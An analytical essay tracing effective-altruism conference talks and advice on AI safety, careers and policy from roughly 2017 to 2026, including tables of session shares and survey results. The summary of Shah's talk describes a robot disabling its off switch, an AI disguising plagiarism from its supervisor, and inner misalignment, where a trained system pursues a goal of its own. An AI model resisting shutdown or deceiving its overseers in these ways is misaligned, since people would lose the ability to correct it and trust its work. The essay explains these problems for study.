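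Christiano concentrated on alignment and used the idea of an "alignment tax", the extra cost of making a system safe. If an aligned system costs 1% more than a careless one, most developers will probably pay. If it costs ten times as much, a company in a race may not. Technical researchers can try to lower the tax, while people in policy can make developers more able or willing to pay it and help society handle the effects of AI. The newsletter's example was GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019. Worries about publishing it led researchers to work on detecting machine-written text and to coordinate on when not to release a model.

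The newsletter's author largely agreed with Christiano's emphasis. A system with the right motives would check with people before it did anything unusual and irreversible, so its other faults would matter less. This depends on the system recognising which actions are irreversible, and the robot with the lilies wouldn't ask first because it doesn't recognise that anything is wrong.

Christiano's map compares kinds of AI work and leaves out other causes, such as malaria and factory farming. He took it as given that AI was worth caring about. Neither his note nor the summary contains evidence that AI is dangerous or an appeal to change career, and he recommended the talk mainly to people who wanted to understand his work. Both texts are short, however, and he may have said more about his reasons on stage.

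### Shah's survey, 2020

Rohin Shah's *What's been happening in AI alignment?* (2020) covered two years of progress in the field. Shah was then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and wrote the *Alignment Newsletter*. He told his audience that the talk assumed no technical knowledge of AI but did assume "basic familiarity with the arguments for AI risk". He hoped it would help them work out which parts of the field they found exciting.

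Shah still made the case briefly. Powerful AI will transform the world, Shah argued, and systems smarter than people could come to dominate it, as people came to dominate the habitats of gorillas. This needn't end in catastrophe, but developers should have a sound technical reason to expect that what they build will be good for people. Shah thought they lacked such a reason and that alignment researchers were trying to provide one.

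His argument puts the burden of proof on those who build AI. Someone can accept it without having a view about 10^16 future lives or putting a number on the risk. Because it relies on neither, it can't show that a researcher would do more good in AI safety than in malaria research.

Most of the talk was a list of problems and the solutions that people had proposed:

| Problem | What could go wrong | Main proposals |
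|---|---|---|
| Society isn't ready for AI | Countries fight with better weapons, or make poor values permanent | Combine everyone's preferences; improve the methods of philosophy |
| Powerful optimisers produce extreme results | Everyday reasoning misses what they will do | Study how intelligence works, including agents that are part of the world they act on |
| Specification, or "outer alignment" | Designers can't write down exactly what they want | Let the system learn it from people |
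| "Inner alignment" | A trained system pursues a different goal in new situations | Search for situations in which it behaves badly, and train on them |
| Preventing catastrophe | A system tries to do harm anyway | Penalise large effects; let it only answer questions; isolate it |

Shah left out interpretability, the study of what goes on inside AI systems, because it would help with almost everything on the list.

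He spent longest on specification. One approach is the "assistance game", in which a person knows what they want but can't explain it, and a machine has to work it out while helping. Shah said that such a machine would let people switch it off. A simple example shows why. Suppose a robot thinks its plan is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 to its owner, who knows which. If the robot blocks the off switch and goes ahead, it can expect:

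½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0

If it leaves the switch alone, the owner will stop the bad plan and allow the good one:

½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5

So the robot serves its own goal better if it defers. But if the owner makes the wrong choice a fraction *e* of the time, the robot can expect only 5 − 10*e*, and it has no reason to defer to an owner who is wrong half the time. This is part of the difficulty Shah went on to describe. A machine that learns from people needs a good model of how their behaviour reflects their preferences, and social scientists have long found that hard to build. Assistance games also take an enormous amount of computation to solve.

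Other researchers proposed that people demonstrate a task or judge behaviour that the machine suggests. Training on human feedback uses the second approach. Shah argued that a system that learns only from what people can do or recognise as good won't find something better. AlphaGo could play a move that no human would have made because the rules of Go determine who wins, but most tasks have no such rule. The proposed solution was to train a system to approximate what a person would decide after, say, 1,000 years of thought.

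A supervisor can also miss cheating. Shah gave the example of a machine that is supposed to write a new novel and has access to a library. It copies passages from five books and joins them into a text that reads well. To catch it, the supervisor might have to search thousands of books, which takes far more work than the copying did. The problem would disappear if the supervisor had all the information the machine had, including where it got its sentences. Shah said the technical term for this is "ascription universality" and referred listeners elsewhere for the details.

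Shah explained inner alignment with noughts and crosses. Suppose you search through computer programs for one that plays the game well. Early on you find programs with a useful habit, such as starting in the centre. Eventually you find one that looks ahead through the possible moves and picks the best. This program does its own searching and has its own goal, which is to get three in a row. If it then plays Connect Four, where a player needs four in a row, it may keep making threes and lose badly. Training a neural network is also a search, so even with a perfect specification it might produce a system with its own goal, one that matches the designers' goal in training but differs from it elsewhere.

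The main proposed remedy was adversarial training, in which a person or another AI looks for situations where the system would misbehave, so that developers can penalise the misbehaviour. The method works only if the adversary finds the situations that matter. Shah thought it plausible that researchers might one day prove mathematically that a system would behave, but he wasn't sure whether people in the field were optimistic about this.

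Shah's examples of the robot, the novelist and the Connect Four player are illustrations, not experiments he reported. They explain what might go wrong but don't show how likely it is. He also told his audience that virtually everyone in the field agreed with the basic argument for its work, but this is weak support because people who disagree seldom enter it.

Shah only urged listeners to read his literature review and didn't mention vacancies or donations, but he addressed them as people who might soon be choosing a research programme. He listed disagreements about whether AI would improve in jumps, whether one system would do everything or many would each do one task, and whether existing methods would be enough with more computing power. Many programmes make sense only if one of these questions has a particular answer, and he suggested that a researcher who changes their mind about the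 answer might switch programmes. Garfinkel had treated sudden jumps as a reason to doubt the whole case, while Shah treated them as relevant to which kind of alignment research to do.

### Advice to students, October 2020

Buck Shlegeris spoke on 24 October 2020 at the online EA Student Summit, whose audience was at an age when people choose careers. In *How I think students should orient to AI safety* (Shlegeris, 2020), he advised students to try to assess for themselves the arguments for AI safety and the proposals for achieving it. He claimed that they could do this and that it was useful.

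The official page for Shlegeris's talk has a two-sentence summary and a note that nobody had made a transcript. The summary doesn't mention any cause besides AI, or give his reasons for worrying about AI or his evidence. It is clearer about his request, which was that students think before deferring to anyone. Garfinkel had asked for something similar two years earlier.

In *Chance that "AI safety basically [doesn't need] to be solved"*, Kierans recalls Shlegeris telling newcomers to "think through the entire problem", from the concrete dangers to how to deal with them. To practise, Kierans, Nicholas Turner and several other students set up a small forecasting workshop. At one meeting they took a question from Elicit, a forecasting website, about the chance that people will solve AI safety by default unless they are "completely careless". Only two people had answered it there, and their average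 estimate was 17.5%.

The group started with definitions, asking what would count as solving AI safety, who "we" were, and how careless someone had to be to count as careless. One suggestion was that an AI is safe if it transforms the world without causing a catastrophe. The members thought they had made such questions a little more concrete. Taking part in a workshop is a much smaller step than starting a career, and surveys are better evidence of whether talks changed careers, but it is unusual to be able to trace what listeners did with a speaker's advice.

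Two other sessions at the Summit dealt more directly with what to do next. In one, Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy discussed, largely from a longtermist perspective, when students should build skills and credentials for later and when they should try to do something useful immediately. The Centre for Effective Altruism published a transcript of that talk. The other session, *Artificial intelligence career stories* (2020), has no transcript. The transcripts from these years include Shah's full survey of research but neither of the Summit's two sessions on how students should approach AI.

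### 80,000 Hours turns to AI, 2025

80,000 Hours had ranked risks from AI as the most pressing problem since 2016, while continuing to advise people on many others. On 20 March 2025 it announced on the EA Forum that it would focus more on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Bowerman (2025) posted the announcement, *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI*, jointly with the organisation's own account.

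80,000 Hours' *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025) said the organisation would put its proactive effort into helping people work on a safe transition to AGI. It would keep its old articles online but probably write no new ones on unrelated topics for the foreseeable future. Its job board would still list other roles, but they would have to meet a higher standard. It would still cover biosecurity where AI affected it. The shift was smaller for the advisers, who already gave priority to people interested in AI, than for the podcast, which had covered many subjects.

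80,000 Hours gave three main reasons for its decision. AGI might arrive within a decade, much sooner than most of its staff would have predicted five years before. There was a chance to influence the technology before laws and norms became fixed, and 80,000 Hours was in a position to help more people use that chance. It presented the decision as the result of comparing causes, saying that it still aimed to do the most good and was not attached to any one problem. People who came to it for advice after that would hear about the conclusion more often than about the comparison behind it.

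80,000 Hours called the decision a bet and acknowledged that it would make other causes more neglected. By the movement's method of choosing problems, that makes an extra person working on them more valuable. 80,000 Hours encouraged others to start careers services for those causes. It didn't think that everyone who wanted to do as much good as possible should work on AI, and it warned that someone working at an AI company could accidentally do a great deal of harm.

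Critics could object to the forecast, or accept it and still prefer an organisation that covered many causes. In *80000 hours pivots to AI and how EA should handle community*, someone who described themselves as young and new to the movement thought the decision might be justified but was wary because so few people outside the organisation had had a say in it. For a newcomer, 80,000 Hours had been a general introduction to doing good with a career.

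The statement is good evidence of what 80,000 Hours decided, but weak evidence of what conference speakers asked for. The recorded careers sessions from 2023 to 2026 have not been checked, so it is not known whether they narrowed in the same way.

80,000 Hours first wrote that AGI was plausible by 2030, but in early 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade". It explained that it now thought AGI more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than before 2030, though it gave neither period more than a 50% chance. It kept the same strategy, but the revision could matter more for students, given Cotton-Barratt's warning that long training might finish too late. A student who began a five-year doctorate in the autumn of 2025 will finish in 2030, which is too late under the first forecast but perhaps just in time under the second.

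## Talks that asked for policy and political work

A safety method that places little burden on developers helps only if they use it. Christiano left the task of getting them to use it to people in policy, and Dafoe had argued in 2017 that companies and countries in a race would be tempted to skip their safety tests. Neither had said who ought to act first. In *Why Companies Should be Leading on AI Governance*, the transcript of a 2018 EA Global talk, Leung (2019) argued that AI companies should act first.

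### Leung on companies, 2018

Jade Leung defined governance as the norms, processes and institutions that steer a group of actors towards solving a shared problem, in this case across borders. She wanted it to make advanced AI safe and beneficial, but admitted that nobody knew how safe was safe enough or who should get the benefits. In the meantime she would settle for arrangements that could adapt to new information and gave enough people a say.

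Leung agreed that governments usually lead on such problems, because they can pass laws, people accept their authority, and they have a duty to provide what markets don't. But Leung thought that AI was changing faster than legislation could, and that few officials understood it well enough to judge where it was going. They would therefore either clamp down out of fear or do too little too late. The leading AI companies, by contrast, employed the experts, saw new results first and already worked in many countries.

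She expected some listeners to think she had "drunk some private sector Kool-Aid", but she was arguing that the pursuit of profit could make companies behave well, not that companies were kind. A firm that ignores public concerns may end up with costly regulation, or lose customers and staff, and no firm can sell anything if society collapses. Her best example was companies that make DNA to order. They began screening for customers who might misuse it, and a couple of years after most were doing so, the US government made screening its policy.

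The example shows that companies can start a safety practice, but they could screen orders without holding back their main product. The argument about collapse is weaker, because a company keeps the profit from a risky release and shares the damage. Suppose five companies could each earn $10 billion by releasing a risky system, and each release does $30 billion of damage that the five share equally. If only one company releases its system, it bears $6 billion of the damage and comes out $4 billion ahead. If all five do, each loses $20 billion. Each company's self-interest causes this problem, which is the kind that governance is supposed to solve.

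In the discussion, somebody asked why anyone should trust companies with the largest questions when they hadn't fixed biased algorithms. Leung said the pressure on them probably hadn't been strong enough, and that researchers still disagreed about what counted as fair. She accepted that companies aren't democratic but thought it might be worth giving up some democracy for speed and better design. She said only a handful of AI companies really mattered, so people could try to persuade individual founders. She didn't know what anyone could do if the companies went the wrong way, and said, "if you've got a solution, please come tell me."

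She appealed mainly to the companies. Listeners could infer that they should help pressure those companies, but she didn't name a job to apply for or a law to support.

On the EA Forum, one reader accused her of attacking a straw man. The reader said a government can set broad principles and let experts write the details, let companies choose their methods as long as they show that they have taken precautions, or make senior executives legally responsible. Two or three years later, somebody asked whether the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the Oxford group that Dafoe led, still agreed with Leung. Markus, who worked there, preferred to consider each area of policy separately. He thought companies were well placed to help develop technical standards but not to advise on changing US antitrust law, and he wasn't sure that their reasons to behave well outweighed their other incentives.

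### Posts in the US government

80,000 Hours encouraged people in 2019 to work in the kind of institution Leung had called ill-equipped. Its *The case for building expertise to work on US AI policy* announced a long article on the subject and the appointment of Niel Bowerman as its specialist on AI policy careers. The announcement was written career advice, not a conference talk, though Bowerman had spoken at EA Global in Melbourne in 2015.

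80,000 Hours agreed with Leung that governments lacked expertise, but drew the opposite conclusion. It argued that a government could start or prevent a race in which everyone neglected safety, so thoughtful people who understood AI should work in government, and it thought there was room for hundreds of them. It had interviewed three senior US officials, three federal employees and three congressional staffers, as well as former advisers and AI researchers. It called the path high-risk and high-reward, since many who took it might achieve little. It also warned foreigners that some of the best posts wouldn't be open to them.

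80,000 Hours' *Working in US AI policy* (2019), which survives in a version from July 2023, suggests working at the Department of Defense, the intelligence agencies, the State Department or the White House science office, and says that people will probably move between government, companies and think tanks. To show how much influence an official might have, 80,000 Hours divided the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year by the number of people at each level. It gave a budget of $1.2 trillion and a share of $425 million for each of about 4,000 political appointees. But $1.2 trillion divided by 4,000 is $300 million, and the article's per-person figures fit a budget of about $1.7 trillion.

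Both amounts are enormous, but neither measures what one person can change. 80,000 Hours pointed out that it was counting the same money several times by crediting it to both an appointee and the appointee's staff, who can't all control it. The interviews are more informative. Federal employees said they had done good more often by stopping harmful policies than by starting useful ones. But 80,000 Hours couldn't check their stories, and people who had achieved nothing in government may have left before anyone interviewed them.

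The article's wording also changed between 2019 and 2023. The opening had described the subject as the long-term effects of AI, and the revision added "potentially catastrophic risks". "There is room for hundreds" became "there is potentially room". The revision lists slowing AI down as a possible aim of AI policy if AI gets ahead of people's ability to keep it safe. In 2017 Dafoe had told his audience that stopping was politically infeasible. In November 2025 80,000 Hours published a successor, *The US AI policy landscape*, on its website, which gave readers something close to a list of employers, though not through a talk, by naming particular places to work within each of five kinds of policy institution.

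### Zhang on public opinion, 2020

Leung had relied on public opinion to keep companies honest. Baobao Zhang, a political scientist at Harvard and a GovAI affiliate, had measured that opinion. She spoke for ten minutes at the online conference EAGxVirtual 2020, in a talk titled *How social science research can inform AI governance*, and then took questions. She said that companies and governments had published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI and were beginning to turn them into policy, and that social scientists could help them do it well.

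In the summer of 2018 she and Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans. Each person rated five problems chosen at random from a list of 13, so each problem got about 770 ratings. On average people considered all 13 important. Data privacy, cyber attacks, mass surveillance and digital manipulation were among the problems they thought both important and likely to affect many people. People with degrees in computer science or engineering rated every problem as less important than others did. Trust in the organisations developing and managing AI was low to moderate, with the military rated fairly well and Facebook rated badly.

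An audience member asked whether the list had included an invented problem, to see whether people would call that important too. It hadn't, and Zhang said she could add one next time. Without that check, it's hard to know how much of the concern was about AI and how much came from people's readiness to call any listed problem important. The result also makes Leung's plan harder, because a public that considers everything important doesn't tell a company what to fix first. A company could satisfy people about privacy while racing to build something dangerous.

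Zhang described two proposals from colleagues. One would reward people who found bias or safety faults in AI systems. Under the other, a "windfall clause", companies would promise in advance to give away a large part of any enormous profits from AI. She didn't ask the audience to campaign for either, and her own research suggested that such campaigns might be hard. Many workers underestimated the chance that machines would take over their jobs, and correcting them didn't increase their support for redistribution.

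Zhang asked for more social scientists. She said they could work at technology companies, advise governments, or join think tanks such as Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, and should learn to write well for all of these readers. GovAI had money and would soon be hiring a project manager and researchers, including someone to help with surveys. When the moderator said that jobs at effective altruist organisations were extremely competitive and asked how short of people the field really was, Zhang could not give a figure.

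She was also worried about talk of an AI arms race. She encouraged Europeans to work with Chinese researchers and said GovAI tried to avoid writing anything that might raise tensions between countries.

### The US and China, 2023

Three years later, a panel at EA Global in Boston discussed those tensions. The Centre for Effective Altruism published an edited transcript, and The Nonlinear Library released an audio version, *The US-China Relationship and Catastrophic Risk (EAG Boston transcript)* (2024). In 2018, Garfinkel had complained that hardly anyone had studied whether AI would destabilise relations between great powers. The conference now had specialists to discuss the question, but they also covered nuclear weapons and biology, and talked most about nuclear weapons.

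Tong Zhao, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, feared that a war over Taiwan could turn nuclear. China was moving towards a system that would let it launch missiles as soon as it detected an attack. An American strike on North Korea, he said, might look to China like a strike on its north-east. China and the United States might both use AI to interpret such warnings and decide how to respond. He also thought that each side poorly understood the other's fears.

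The other panellist, whom the transcript calls Bill, worked at a think tank and described himself as perhaps its biggest China hawk. He argued that every risk from AI was more acute in China. In his account, the government covers up disasters, so people forget them; it sets very ambitious technological goals, such as leading the world in AI by 2030; and it rewards officials who hide problems until they become catastrophes. He cited a 2022 poll in which the Chinese were the most optimistic people in the world about AI and Americans were among the least. The poll measured public attitudes, which can differ from those of engineers. He also repeated a story he had heard from a friend, about a professor in Beijing who compared AI to nuclear weapons and wanted China to be "the first to detonate".

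Bill and Zhao disagreed about American limits on selling advanced computer chips to China. Bill thought the limits were working and would keep working for some time. Zhao objected that the US hadn't told China what it could do to get them relaxed, so China saw them as an attempt to hold back its whole economy. Bill wanted stronger deterrence over Taiwan and an effort to recruit Chinese AI and biological engineers and keep them in America. He saw little use in another crisis hotline, because China didn't answer the two that existed. Zhao recommended more meetings between experts and American policies that would encourage a more open Chinese society.

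All of this was advice to the US government. The two panellists named more specific measures than Leung or Zhang had, but neither told the audience to take a job or write to a politician. Someone already working on China policy in Washington could have used the advice right away. The session would also have taught a student a good deal about the problem, but nothing about how to enter the field.

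### Ngo's three waves, 2024

A year later in Boston, shortly before the US presidential election, Richard Ngo warned that effective altruists who tried to influence policy might make things worse. He published the lightly edited text the following March as *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (Ngo, 2025). He began with a "very stylized history" of effective altruism and AI safety in three waves.

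| Wave | What happened | What people needed to be good at |
|---|---|---|
| Orientation, 2005 to 2013 | Bostrom's institute and blogs such as LessWrong set out the main ideas; the Oxford effective altruists got started | Thinking past accepted assumptions, and looking for the largest effect they could have |
| Mobilisation | *Superintelligence* came out; OpenAI and Open Philanthropy began; DeepMind formed a safety team | Getting things done, betting on a few huge successes, and keeping to moral rules |
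| Influence at scale | FTX collapsed; OpenAI launched ChatGPT; governments held safety summits and set up institutes | Adapting quickly, making sure the effect is good, and having good character |

He matched each wave with a school of ethics. Consequentialists judge an action by its results, which suits people looking for neglected ways to do good. Once these people start running companies and charities, they can find reasons to lie or manipulate others for a good result. They then need deontology, meaning rules they won't break even when breaking them looks useful. He gave FTX as an extreme example of what happens without such rules.

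Ngo thought rules aren't enough in politics, because there are few clear lines and a person can do great harm without crossing any. He therefore recommended virtue ethics, which asks what sort of person to be. People who do the right things for the right reasons are also easier to trust. He didn't want to put people driven by guilt or a sense of heroic duty in charge of sensitive decisions.

His argument about scale begins with how founders and funders take risks. When a company goes bust, the damage mostly ends there. Suppose a funder puts $1 million into each of 20 projects, 19 fail, and one returns $50 million. The funder is $30 million ahead. But if one of the failures also does $50 million of harm to other people, the overall result is a loss of $20 million. Someone who helps write a bad law on AI can do harm on that scale, so backing many long shots and waiting for a winner is no longer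 sensible.

Ngo used environmentalism as a warning. He claimed that it had caused climate change by blocking nuclear power, and that environmental law had become the biggest obstacle to building clean energy in America. He also criticized environmentalists for opposing geoengineering, campaigning against overpopulation in ways that hurt poor countries, and blocking golden rice, a crop modified to supply vitamin A. He credited them with directing money to solar power. He called the slides deliberately provocative and told the audience to take them at about 80% of their stated strength.

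Then he imagined how AI safety might go wrong in a similar way. People who worry about AI might:

- speed up its development;
- restrict the release of open models, and so slow research into how models work;
- put control of AI in so few hands that a takeover becomes easier;
- get badly designed rules passed that prevent companies from using safety techniques, or so much bureaucracy that new firms can't start;
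- damage relations between the US and China;
- make AI annoying to use.

In the second half of the talk, Ngo attempted the broad political thinking he wanted from others. He proposed that two forces were shaping the world. Technology lets very talented people affect far more of the world than they used to, and bureaucracy keeps growing. People who fear the first force tend to see AI as a source of anarchy, where a few terrorists could make a biological weapon, and they want central control. People who fear bureaucracy worry that a government, a company or an AI will gain too much power, and they want to spread AI widely. He associated the first group with Democrats and the East Coast, and the second with Republicans, Silicon Valley and Elon Musk. He leaned towards the second group but thought both had reasonable concerns.

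He expected almost everyone to become "an AI safety person" as AI became more powerful, and feared that the two groups would become as hostile to each other as the political parties. Zhang had given a similar warning in 2020, when she noticed that Democrats and Republicans already disagreed about facial recognition.

Ngo asked his audience how to bridge the gap. He suggested rules with strong checks and balances, like those of the US Constitution, and more thought about how to govern with AI, for instance by having it give a neutral opinion in a political dispute. He compared the movement to first responders, who are essential in an emergency but will make a mess if they try to do the whole job. He also planned to offer roughly $2,000 to $5,000 for good written accounts of the movement's mistakes. He didn't propose a bill or tell anyone to apply for a job.

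### What readers objected to

Raemon, a LessWrong reader, thought "be virtuous" didn't tell anybody what to do. Raemon argued that it mattered which virtues people had, and that environmentalists had lacked some particular ones. The lack of specific guidance is a serious gap in the talk, because a careful, honest person can still support a law that backfires, and most of Ngo's examples of harm are mistakes about consequences.

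Noosphere89 denied that environmentalists had caused climate change, since companies were already extracting and selling fossil fuels. He thought more attention to consequences was most of what was missing, which is nearly the opposite of Ngo's advice. He doubted that AI safety would become mainstream in time, and thought the movement should be ready to win a fight over AI if human survival required it.

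Several readers attacked Ngo's facts. He had said that the American economy had grown twice as fast as Europe's over 20 years and blamed regulation. One reader on the EA Forum answered with a calculation. From 2000 to 2022 the US economy grew by about 55% and the EU's by 35%, but the American population grew by about 20% and the European by only 5%. Growth per person is therefore:

US: 1.55 ÷ 1.20 = 1.29

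EU: 1.35 ÷ 1.05 = 1.29

On these figures both grew by 29% per person, so there is no difference for regulation to explain. Ngo's published text marks another of his claims about the growth of government, on the number of employees, as incorrect. His general warning doesn't depend on either claim, but his account of the two political forces is weaker without them.

The sharpest dispute was about Musk, whom Ngo had presented as a champion of decentralised AI. Isopropylpod replied that Musk stood to gain from centralisation, and cited reports that his company's chatbot had been told to ignore criticism of him. Ngo didn't accept that this proved Musk's intentions. After another reader, habryka, offered to bet that Musk would openly support censoring his critics within a year, Ngo conceded that he should have distinguished what people say they stand for from what they want. He wrote that it was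 more accurate to say such people favour decentralisation until they can centralise power themselves. This also changes the advice, because a compromise with people who only claim to want checks and balances may not last.

Others said that the left also fears concentrated power, as its campaigns against large technology companies show, and that Ngo's examples would put off anyone who didn't share his politics. Ngo admitted that the attack on environmentalism had probably been "a bit of an own goal". But he defended his general approach, saying he would rather change a few people's minds a great deal than move the average listener. That is close to betting on a few big successes, which he had told the movement to stop doing.

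### Do the three waves fit the talks?

The recordings are no test of the first wave, because almost all of it came before the conferences. They fit the second wave better. Dafoe was recruiting for a new field in 2017, and Leung and Zhang worked for a group that hadn't existed a few years earlier. The Boston panel of 2023 also fits the third wave, because the panelists discussed decisions that only governments could make.

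Ngo's waves describe how much power the movement had better than they describe which concerns its speakers raised at each stage. He thought the danger of doing harm became pressing when the movement gained influence, but Bostrom spent most of a talk on it in 2014, when the movement had very little. Cotton-Barratt warned in 2017 that a false alarm would make people less willing to listen later. Garfinkel was still asking in 2018 whether the basic ideas were right, and Kidd and Fodor debated the same question in Australia in 2023. Leung was discussing a worldwide system of governance four years before ChatGPT.

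There is also little evidence about the third wave. By July 2026 the US-China panel was the only session that the EA Global forum account had posted since March 2021. Ngo's talk is available to read because he published it himself. Speakers who write essays and want debate are more likely to publish their talks than an official who gave a practical session on drafting a bill, so the available texts may make the conferences look more abstract than they were.

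### Laws and a pause, 2025 and 2026

The movement's official list, *Upcoming conferences*, gives no programme for the 2026 conferences. Without programmes or transcripts, nobody can tell whether speakers there asked people to support a law or a pause in AI development.

Speakers at other events did make such requests. In *Frontier Model Safety*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, New York state legislator Alex Bores described his state's legislation on the most advanced AI systems. He warned that time to pass such laws was running out and urged listeners to contact their own state legislators. Contacting a legislator takes an afternoon and no qualifications, whereas the career 80,000 Hours recommended can take a decade to build.

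PauseAI, which campaigns to halt development of the most powerful AI systems, held its own conference in 2026. According to a summary of *Reflections on PauseCon 2026*, a post on the EA Forum, attendees made signs, trained in lobbying, went to meetings and joined a protest. Local organisers described approaching people at festivals and repeatedly contacting their representatives. The writer left with a more favourable view of PauseAI because its strategy seemed more reasonable than expected. One sympathetic account can't show whether the lobbying changed any votes.

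## Counts of sessions and surveys of attendees

In 2022 a writer on the EA Forum counted the topics at that year's EA Global and EAGx conferences and found about three on AI or longtermism for every one on anything else. Someone who had looked through the programme of EA Global in London replied with a count of 12 longtermist sessions and 9 others, a ratio of 4 to 3. That count left out office hours and topics that belonged to neither side, such as founding a startup.

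The two counts cover different conferences, so both could be right. The second writer didn't know where to find agendas for EAGx events they hadn't attended. But in London, a ratio of 3 to 1 would have meant about 16 longtermist sessions out of 21.

Neither writer counted AI separately. Only four of the 21 titles name AI or an AI method. One session was a role-play about AI futures, another asked how "freaked out" people should be about AI, and a third was a workshop on research projects in AI safety. The fourth demonstrated a tool for looking inside transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models. Four out of 21 is 19%, or about a fifth. Depending on how one sorts the list, longtermism either led the programme comfortably or was in the minority:

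| How to sort the 21 sessions | Result |
|---|---|
| The second writer's categories | 12 longtermist, 9 other |
| The same, without five sessions the writer thought might fit neither | 10 longtermist, 6 other |
| Biosecurity and weapons of mass destruction moved to "other" | 9 longtermist, 12 other |
| AI against everything else, by title | 4 AI, 17 other |
| By cause, by title | 4 AI, 3 biosecurity and weapons, 3 animals, 3 poverty and development, 8 everything else |

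The second writer doubted that biosecurity and nuclear war fitted cleanly under longtermism, writing that "these are not natural categories". People who care only about the present also have enough reason to prevent biological disasters and nuclear war.

Some sessions may also have covered AI without naming it in their titles. The session on information security may have been partly about protecting AI models from theft, and the one on finding longtermist talent may have sent people into AI safety. If every longtermist session except those on biosecurity and weapons was about AI, AI's share would be 9 out of 21, or 43%. Even this generous upper limit leaves most of the sessions to other subjects. These shares don't account for attendance, so a workshop for 20 counts the same as a keynote for 500.

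### The organisers' figures

The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Moderation and Content* gives an official split of content by subject at EA Global and EAGx for the same year. Subjects that cut across causes, such as policy, rationality and how to compare causes, made up 54% of the content. Of the rest, roughly 50% was on existential risk, especially AI and pandemics, 20% on animal welfare, 20% on global development and 10% on other causes.

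CEA's new chief executive published figures for 2023 the following August. According to Zach, in *CEA will continue to take a principles-first approach to EA*, 33% of the content on EA Global's three main stages cut across causes. Of the remainder, 64% was on existential risk, 21% on global health and development, and 15% on animals. The two sets of figures are easier to compare as shares of all the content that CEA counted:

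| Subject | 2022, EA Global and EAGx | 2023, EA Global main stages |
|---|---|---|
| Across causes | 54% | 33% |
| Existential risk | 23% | 43% |
| Global health and development | 9% | 14% |
| Animal welfare | 9% | 10% |
| Other causes | 5% | none listed |

In CEA's figures for 2022, existential risk got as much of the programme as all other causes combined if we exclude sessions that cut across causes, and less than a quarter of the programme if we include them. Neither calculation gives a ratio near 3 to 1. CEA doesn't give a separate figure for AI in either year.

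Existential risk's share of sessions seems to have almost doubled between 2022 and 2023, but much of the increase may come from a change in what CEA counted. Zach notes that the cross-cause share is higher when the count includes meetups, workshops and speed meetings, which take place away from the main stages. Among sessions devoted to a particular cause, existential risk's share rose from 50% to 64%, and some of that rise could also be due to leaving out EAGx. Two years of data, counted under different definitions, are too few to establish a trend.

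CEA's 2024 Bay Area conference was unusual in having a theme, global catastrophic risks. Zach's reasons were the funder's priorities, a wish to try events on specific causes, and the kind of people who usually attended in the Bay Area. The 2025 conference there had no such theme. A forum summary of *Three journeys for effective altruism*, the chief executive's opening talk in London in 2024, includes the expectation that AI safety would remain the most featured cause.

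### How CEA decides the balance

CEA says it puts principles, such as paying attention to how many individuals a problem affects, before causes. It doesn't approve or reject forum posts by cause. But conference slots are limited, so somebody has to decide who gets them.

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has no researchers of its own to rank causes, so it tries to reflect the views of people heavily involved in the movement, including its founders, its most engaged members and specialists in comparing causes. CEA's rough research suggested that each of these groups would, on average, assign more than half of the movement's future resources to reducing existential risk. CEA gives existential risk somewhat less space than those views imply. It explains that if 80% of the content covered one cause, people might think they were meant to choose it, however carefully the speakers presented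 the alternatives.

Under this policy, conferences should lean slightly less towards existential risk than introductory materials do, because newcomers need more explanation of AI than of bed nets, while people at a conference already know the basics and can pick their sessions. In practice, existential risk made up 50% of the cause-specific content in both. But a larger share of the introductory content, two-thirds, discussed causes, so existential risk took up about 33% of all introductory content, compared with 23% of the conference programme in 2022.

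CEA deliberately gives little weight to what the whole membership thinks. Zach considers it wrong to copy the results of community surveys, since some respondents have thought about the question much more than others. He sees members as CEA's team, not its customers. But he worries that relying on insiders creates an echo chamber. CEA might use a survey of people at a leaders' meeting to justify more work on existential risk, then invite more people who do that work to the next meeting and get an even stronger result.

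A reader of his post thought that funders could also bias the process, because what CEA can raise money for affects who wants to work there, and the staff then choose which experts to trust. The reader pointed out that existential risk didn't become more important when FTX founder Sam Bankman-Fried started funding work on it, or less important when his fraud came to light. They wanted CEA to tell newcomers when it had practical reasons for favouring a cause, and objected to judging local group organisers by which causes their members choose.

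The balance of a programme therefore reflects the organisers' judgement. CEA also exempts events that don't carry the effective altruism name, so a CEA workshop solely about AI wouldn't appear in these figures.

### What members think should come first

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveys members of the effective altruism movement in its EA Survey. Pedersen and Moss (2025) analysed about 1,850 responses in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*. Many respondents may never have attended a conference, so the results describe the movement rather than the audience at EA Global.

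Respondents rated each cause separately, on a five-point scale. Rethink Priorities' *EAS2020 Cause Prioritization* gives the full wording for an earlier year. The lowest rating means that the cause should get no resources, and the second that it isn't a priority but should get some. The third allows it significant resources, though less than the top priorities. The last two make it a near-top or a top priority. The 2024 results were:

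| Cause | Top priority | Top or near-top priority |
|---|---|---|
| AI risks | 35% | about 70% |
| Global health and poverty | 30% | about 70% |
| Animal welfare | 21% | about 55% |
| Biosecurity | 15% | 62% |
| Mental health | 5% | 19% |

The "top priority" column adds up to 106% even without climate change, nuclear security and several other causes, so some people must have given more than one cause the highest rating. The 35% for AI therefore isn't the share who put AI first. Ballan obscures this in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?*, a summary for Rethink Priorities, by describing AI as slightly more likely than global health to be the "single top cause".

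Slightly different figures for the 2024 survey appear on the EA Forum. Andreu, a newcomer to the forum, noticed that at least 6 of the 11 threads on its front page were about AI and asked how this fitted a movement with many causes. Another user replied that 31% of people in the survey gave top priority to AI and 29% to global poverty and health. Pedersen and Moss report 35% and 30%, and the two causes are close together in both versions.

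When Andreu compared the front page with the "roughly 1/3 of people concerned about AI risks", the other user also corrected this, saying that 86 to 96% were concerned and that 31% was only the share who picked AI as their top cause. The user didn't explain the range, but it's plausible, because someone who thinks AI isn't a priority but deserves some money could count as concerned. The same survey offers a larger number to critics who want to show that AI has taken over and a smaller one to defenders of the movement's breadth.

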